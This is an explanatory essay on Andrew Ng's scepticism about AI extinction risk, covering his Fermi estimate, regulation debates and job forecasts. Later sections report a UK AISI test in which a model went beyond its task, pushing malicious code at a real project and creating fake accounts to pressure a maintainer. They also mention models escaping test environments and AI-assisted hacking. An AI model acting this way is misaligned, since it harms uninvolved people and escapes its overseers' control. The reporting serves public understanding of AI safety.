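None of these failures involves malice or sentience, and researchers could already test possible solutions. To limit side effects, a designer might penalise the robot by d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the room's present state s_i and its starting state s_0. But the robot would then also try to stop people from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. That works better, but suddenly doing nothing could be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

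One experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed was to build a speech recogniser that could detect when its transcripts were uncertain. Recognisers did badly on noisy or accented speech and were usually overconfident about their wrong transcripts. Ng's lab could have worked on this safety problem with the data it already had.

The paper therefore refutes the claim that nobody could do productive work, at least for accidents of this kind. It does less to undermine Ng's other reasons for caution. The paper agrees that talk of extreme scenarios can become needlessly speculative, and Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the five problems "minor issues today". In an interview that August (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei said he preferred problems that researchers could test on existing systems, and hoped the results would shed light on the longer-term ones.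 Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, praised the paper.

Amodei's hope might have been wrong. Early researchers can spend years on systems that nobody ends up building, and a robot with no information that vases matter is a poor model of a chatbot trained on text that mentions millions of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and examined aspects that existing frameworks did not adequately address. But it started from the premise that the original descriptions fit real cases, so the early work was at least partly relevant.

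Amodei also defended researchers who made the same choice as Ng. He told Conn's guest interviewer, Seth Baum, that he didn't mind if a large part of the field only wanted to build better speech systems, as long as enough people worked on safety. He thought too few people had been doing so a year earlier.

### Jobs and limited attention

In February 2015 Ng told Garling that self-driving vehicles could affect 3.5 million American truck drivers, and called talk of killer robots "an unnecessary distraction" from this. He expected AI to displace workers in many fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. At Structure Data he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". He suggested a basic income, meaning regular government payments to everyone, but doubted that the United States was ready for one and thought paying people to study might work better.

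By 2017 Ng was making the complaint more sharply, telling a Stanford audience that people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash job losses and that Silicon Valley should own up to them, as Stanford Graduate School of Business reported. He said the United States had rebuilt its education system when machines took over farm work, and he wanted it to do so again.

In his Quora answer, Ng named no budget or policy that fear of AI had distorted, though governments do have limited time, and a politician who spends a year on killer robots may neglect retraining. A problem that arrives sooner is not necessarily larger, and few economists who study unemployment would otherwise be testing cleaning robots.

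By the 2020 interview, Ng had added bias, inequality and deepfakes to his list of nearer problems. Asked about existential threats, he repeated the Mars joke and apologised to any future viewer who thought him heartless about the children dying there. Fridman then asked about Russell's work on giving AI human values, and Ng called discussions of AGI alignment "a huge distraction". He did not address Russell's point about preparation time.

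Ng's example of a more urgent problem was a self-driving car that fails to brake for a white truck across the road. Earlier in the interview, he had described how a factory inspection system can fail after somebody cuts down a tree outside and changes the light. "We're really not good at this," he said of such changes. This problem is distributional shift, one of the five in Amodei and colleagues' paper. Ng was working on a safety problem, though he thought of it as engineering. In September 2026 he still called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science", according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026).

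## Ng's extinction estimate and the dispute over regulation, 2023–2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed it. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, noted that the signatories included many leading figures who had not signed an earlier letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

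Ng replied on Twitter, "I have to admit, I don't get it," according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. He accepted that AI carried risks of bias, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power, and asked readers for arguments for or against the risk of extinction.

He also sought out people who were worried about AI. In his Halloween newsletter that year, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he wrote that their main concerns were that somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that an AI might drive humans extinct without noticing, as humans have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific", and said he couldn't disprove them, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe us out. In 2015 Ng had allowed that some AI might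 turn evil in hundreds of years, but he now saw no plausible path to extinction.

### One in ten million

On 6 December 2023 Ng took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk hosted by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three other senators. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he argued that averaging experts' opinions was a poor way to measure the danger, because people overestimate the odds of unlikely disasters once they have pictured them. He proposed a Fermi estimate instead, in which one splits the question into steps, guesses a probability for each and multiplies them to get a rough figure.

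Ng's example was an AI takeover that ends in human extinction within 100 years. An AI asked to cut carbon emissions, for instance, might decide the best way is to get rid of people. The last column of the table uses invented, much less confident guesses for comparison.

| Step | Ng's guess | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI goes rogue with an aim that involves wiping out humanity | under 0.1% | 10% |
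| Other leading AI systems fail to expose or stop it | under 1% | 30% |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | under 1% | 10% |
| All three | under 1 in 10 million | 0.3% |

The alternative result is 30,000 times Ng's, although no single guess differs from his by more than a factor of 100. The result therefore depends heavily on the guesses, and Ng supported each of his with a few sentences at most. He also calculated that a risk the size of his estimate would be expected to end humanity about once in a billion years. That assumes the risk stays constant, which is odd for a technology that changes every year.

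Multiplying gives the right answer only if each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have already happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Ng simply said to estimate the chance of each step and multiply. But an AI that has got past every other leading system is probably unusually capable, so it is more likely than average to get dangerous weapons. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the world's defences are far behind an AI that has gone rogue. If they are, each of the two later steps has a 50 percent chance; otherwise neither can happen. Each later step still has a 1 percent chance overall, as in Ng's estimate, but the chance of both is 0.5 percent instead of 0.01 percent. The final estimate is then 1 in 200,000, which is 50 times higher than his.

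His figure also covers only one path to extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, described several others in a statement to the same forum, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). Among them, a person could deliberately make self-preservation an AI's main goal, or competing organisations could gradually hand over their decisions until people have lost control.

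Ng thought malicious use deserved more study than accidents, though he doubted that AI would make a biological attack much easier. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, written the week after the forum, he pointed out that if AI speeds up steps that take 10 percent of the work, the other 90 percent remains. This is true of total effort, but it is less reassuring when a would-be attacker lacks only one piece of expertise.

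Ng's reasoning could also be wrong. A 1 percent chance that the correct figure is 0.3 percent would alone contribute a risk of 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times his estimate.

Ng called the calculation "a hypothetical one" that illustrated the method, admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable and asked for more rigorous study. He added that he believed the risk was "vanishingly small" regardless. In September 2026, Constantin gave one in 10 million as Ng's odds of AI causing human extinction, without his caveats.

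Even so, his method improves on saying "it could happen", because it makes people identify which step they disagree with. Neither Bengio nor Stuart Russell, who also submitted a statement, offered a competing number. They mainly disagreed with Ng about the first step.

### Knowing and doing

Ng put the first step below 0.1 percent because he thought advanced AI systems already knew that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. He had tested this on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He gave it a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and added that humans were the biggest cause of them. However he worded the request, GPT-4 never used the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. The test is good evidence that GPT-4 would avoid the crudest version of the mistake, but much weaker evidence about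 long tasks in which the harmful action is one small step and nothing marks it as catastrophic.

Bengio argued that nobody knew how to build advanced AI that reliably follows its developers' intentions. Developers reward good behaviour and penalise bad during training, but they can't verify which goals a model has acquired. He considered catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", but conceded that there are limits to how confident people can be about dangers nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, thought language models made the problem worse. They learn by imitating people, so they may absorb human goals, and nobody can determine what those goals are or when they might affect the models' behaviour.

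A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, produced evidence relevant to the dispute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was measuring AI models' hacking abilities with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went beyond its task and attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, according to AISI (2026). The maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

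AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A system can therefore have the knowledge that Ng relied on and still act against it, as Russell had argued in his exchange with Rodney Brooks.

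Ng could fairly reply that this was a hacking test with safeguards off, and that nothing the model did came close to threatening humanity. The model also often reasoned that its targets were simulated. But Järviniemi and colleagues judged its justifications for that conclusion invalid, and an AI that wrongly decides real people are simulated is not much less dangerous to them. The incident undermines the main reason Ng gave for assigning such a low probability to his first step. It can't be used to estimate a new probability, because that step requires an AI with an aim that involves killing everyone.

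The evidence on the second step is more mixed. AISI's security team caught the behaviour after noticing unusual data transfers, so the safeguards around the model partly worked. AISI then searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### Attackers and defenders

Ng was also fairly relaxed about AI that finds flaws in software. He told the Senate that if flaws become easier to find, defenders have the advantage because they can fix them. He made an exception for attackers with much better AI than their victims, such as a foreign state attacking a regional bank.

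AI has since become much better at hacking. In May 2026 AISI found that a version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete both of its simulated attack exercises, the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. No model had completed the second before, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations with little human intervention, Fortune reported. The targets included financial institutions, so the attack was close to Ng's exception.

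Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for work on deep learning, gave another example on a panel with Ng in August 2026. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him describing a cheap experimental computer worm that runs on language models. An ordinary worm looks for the same flaw on every machine, but this one can find a new flaw and keep spreading.

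These examples don't show that attackers are winning overall, because defenders have the new tools too. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a defensive security programme called Project Glasswing. But this arrangement fits badly with Ng's expectation that open-sourcing AI, which lets anyone download and modify it, will help make it safe. Defenders have a head start partly because the model is not open. If it were, attackers would get it on the same day and would need to find only one unpatched machine, while defenders would have to write a fix and get it installed everywhere.

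### Motors, models and SB 1047

Ng wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which is a technology, and a medical chatbot to a blender, which is an application. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so governments regulate devices and weapons rather than regulating motors by horsepower. For the same reason, Ng objected to a 2023 White House order that judged a model's risk by the amount of computing used to develop it.

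He still asked for a good deal of regulation. He wanted stricter duties for applications with more users, so that a chatbot reaching 100 million people would have stricter duties than a research project with 100 users. He wanted the law to make large platforms give information to government agencies, academics and journalists, because even a company's own staff may not know what harm it is doing. His example was YouTube, where he said most employees had not realised that the recommendation system amplified hateful content. He also wanted public funding for agencies to draw up realistic AI risk scenarios and estimate the probability of each.

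Bengio and Russell wanted developers to prove that powerful systems were safe before release, as drug companies must. Bengio also wanted this proof before full training. He accepted computing power as an imperfect guide, since people often don't know what an advanced system can do until they have built it. He also wanted a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model could be open source. Russell pointed out that users can easily remove the safeguards from open models.

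The July 2026 attack exposed a gap in Ng's proposal. By his definition, a model being tested in a data centre, without end users, is technology and not yet an application, but the attack happened during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, which Anthropic reported that month, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests because a test environment was misconfigured. Rules for applications alone would not cover such tests, and rules based on the number of users would treat them as minor.

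The analogy worked better against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety assessments and a way to shut models down. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng objected that a developer might be liable if somebody else used its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. He argued that no developer could prevent this, because users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards and trick closed models into ignoring theirs. He said a motor maker with the same liability would shut down or build only tiny motors. He urged readers to speak out against the bill.

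His point about safeguards also supports the other side's case, because if a developer can't secure a model after releasing it, there is more reason to find out beforehand what the model can do.

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems, without considering whether the systems were used in high-risk settings, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. This was close to Ng's argument. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a press release on the California State Senate website that "we are all less safe as a result".

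Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He thanked a long list of other opponents, including the investors Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha. The Chamber of Commerce had also asked for a veto, so it is hard to say how much Ng's own campaigning mattered.

The European Union's AI Act took a broader approach. In *Keep Open Source Free*, Ng praised the act for assessing applications, such as software that sorts job applicants, but criticised the reporting duties it placed on developers of general models. Constantin points out that the act's list of risks includes both the kinds of harm Ng wants governments to prioritise and the loss of control he dismisses.

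### Who profits from fear

In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that the biggest technology companies hoped the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" would lead to strict regulation, Business Insider reported. He repeated the charge in writing to the Senate, saying that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" and keep out new competitors, especially open-source ones. He added that non-profits raised money to fight "phantoms" and that individuals earned speaking fees.

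Part of this is plausible, because a large company can pay for the lawyers and testers needed to comply with a licensing system more easily than a start-up or a group of volunteers can. The company could benefit even if its leaders sincerely believed in the danger.

Hinton replied on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which "does not fit this conspiracy theory". According to Business Insider, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Ng and told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. But LeCun declined to accuse anyone of lying. According to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*, he thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong.

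Commercial motives can't explain Hinton's resignation. They also poorly explain the views of Bengio and Russell, university professors whose proposals would place heavy duties on the largest developers. Ng conceded that many worried people were sincere. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an October 2024 letter, he listed several incentives for spreading fear. He then wrote that any particular person's motives were "hard to guess" and that arguments should rest on their merits, but he has continued to bring up motives.

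Ng also has a financial interest in the dispute. His investment firm, AI Fund, republished his Senate statement on its website. When he wrote in 2023 that talk of extinction was frightening school students away from AI, his evidence came from users of Kira Learning, a company in the fund's portfolio. Start-ups like Kira Learning stand to gain from free models and light regulation. That doesn't make Ng wrong, and he was a sceptic before he had a fund. But anyone who distrusts Altman's warnings because of his business interests has the same reason to distrust Ng's reassurance.

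### From job losses to a "jobapalooza"

Ng's views on employment have changed more than his views on extinction. At Baidu, he treated job losses as a more urgent problem than evil AI. His May 2026 letter, *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, opened with "There will be no AI jobpocalypse." He still expected AI to change many people's work, but he predicted a "jobapalooza" of new employment and called talk of mass unemployment irresponsible.

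His evidence was that companies were still hiring plenty of software engineers, although AI had affected their work more than any other, and that US unemployment was 4.3 percent. He also gave reasons why people might exaggerate. An AI company can charge more if customers compare its price with a $100,000 salary rather than ordinary business software, which costs about $100 to $1,000 per user a year. Employers who overhired during the pandemic look better if they attribute layoffs to AI.

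At the August panel, Ng cited a survey in which 1.4 percent of laid-off people had been replaced by AI. Buntz found a similar result from Gallup, which asked people unemployed because of a layoff why they had lost their jobs. One percent mentioned AI or automation. These surveys are evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass layoffs, but they leave out jobs that companies never advertised.

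That omission matters for the prediction Ng was disputing. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Ng's former colleague at Baidu, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Low unemployment in 2026 counts against the one-year end of that forecast, but the five years run until 2030. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, as saying that past technologies eventually created enough new jobs but that "this may be different".

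### The disputes of 2026

By spring 2026 Ng thought he was winning the argument about extinction. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he cited a British study of messages designed to alarm people about AI. The study found that warnings of extinction had largely failed. Ng wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, but he attacked organisations that searched for whatever message would turn the public against AI. He also supported a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development, so that no single state could hold back the whole country.

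Ng spoke on the August panel, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, with Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who created ImageNet. Hinton called recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments "scary". Ng acknowledged the security risks but objected to the story that AI was becoming "a separate species that could take over the world". He also alleged that companies that had warned of extinction were lobbying to restrict open models.

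Hinton was also suspicious of the companies, but for the opposite reason. He said every industry would prefer not to be regulated, and that AI companies had spent heavily on persuading people that regulation was a brake, whereas he compared it to a steering wheel. Li thought the choice between open and closed AI was a false one. She said that scientists in nuclear physics generally publish their research openly while governments tightly control materials such as uranium. Applied to AI, that might mean leaving most research and models open and restricting the most dangerous ones, which is similar to what Bengio proposed in 2023.

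A month later, on 8 September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, in a post that reached 150 million views. On Bloomberg TV on 17 September, Ng dismissed warnings of extinction as science fiction and said that the industry was again stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. But a researcher who quits a leading AI company and publicly accuses it of recklessness is unlikely to be part of its marketing. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, looked into the wave of posts that followed and found people imitating one another, but no sign of coordination.
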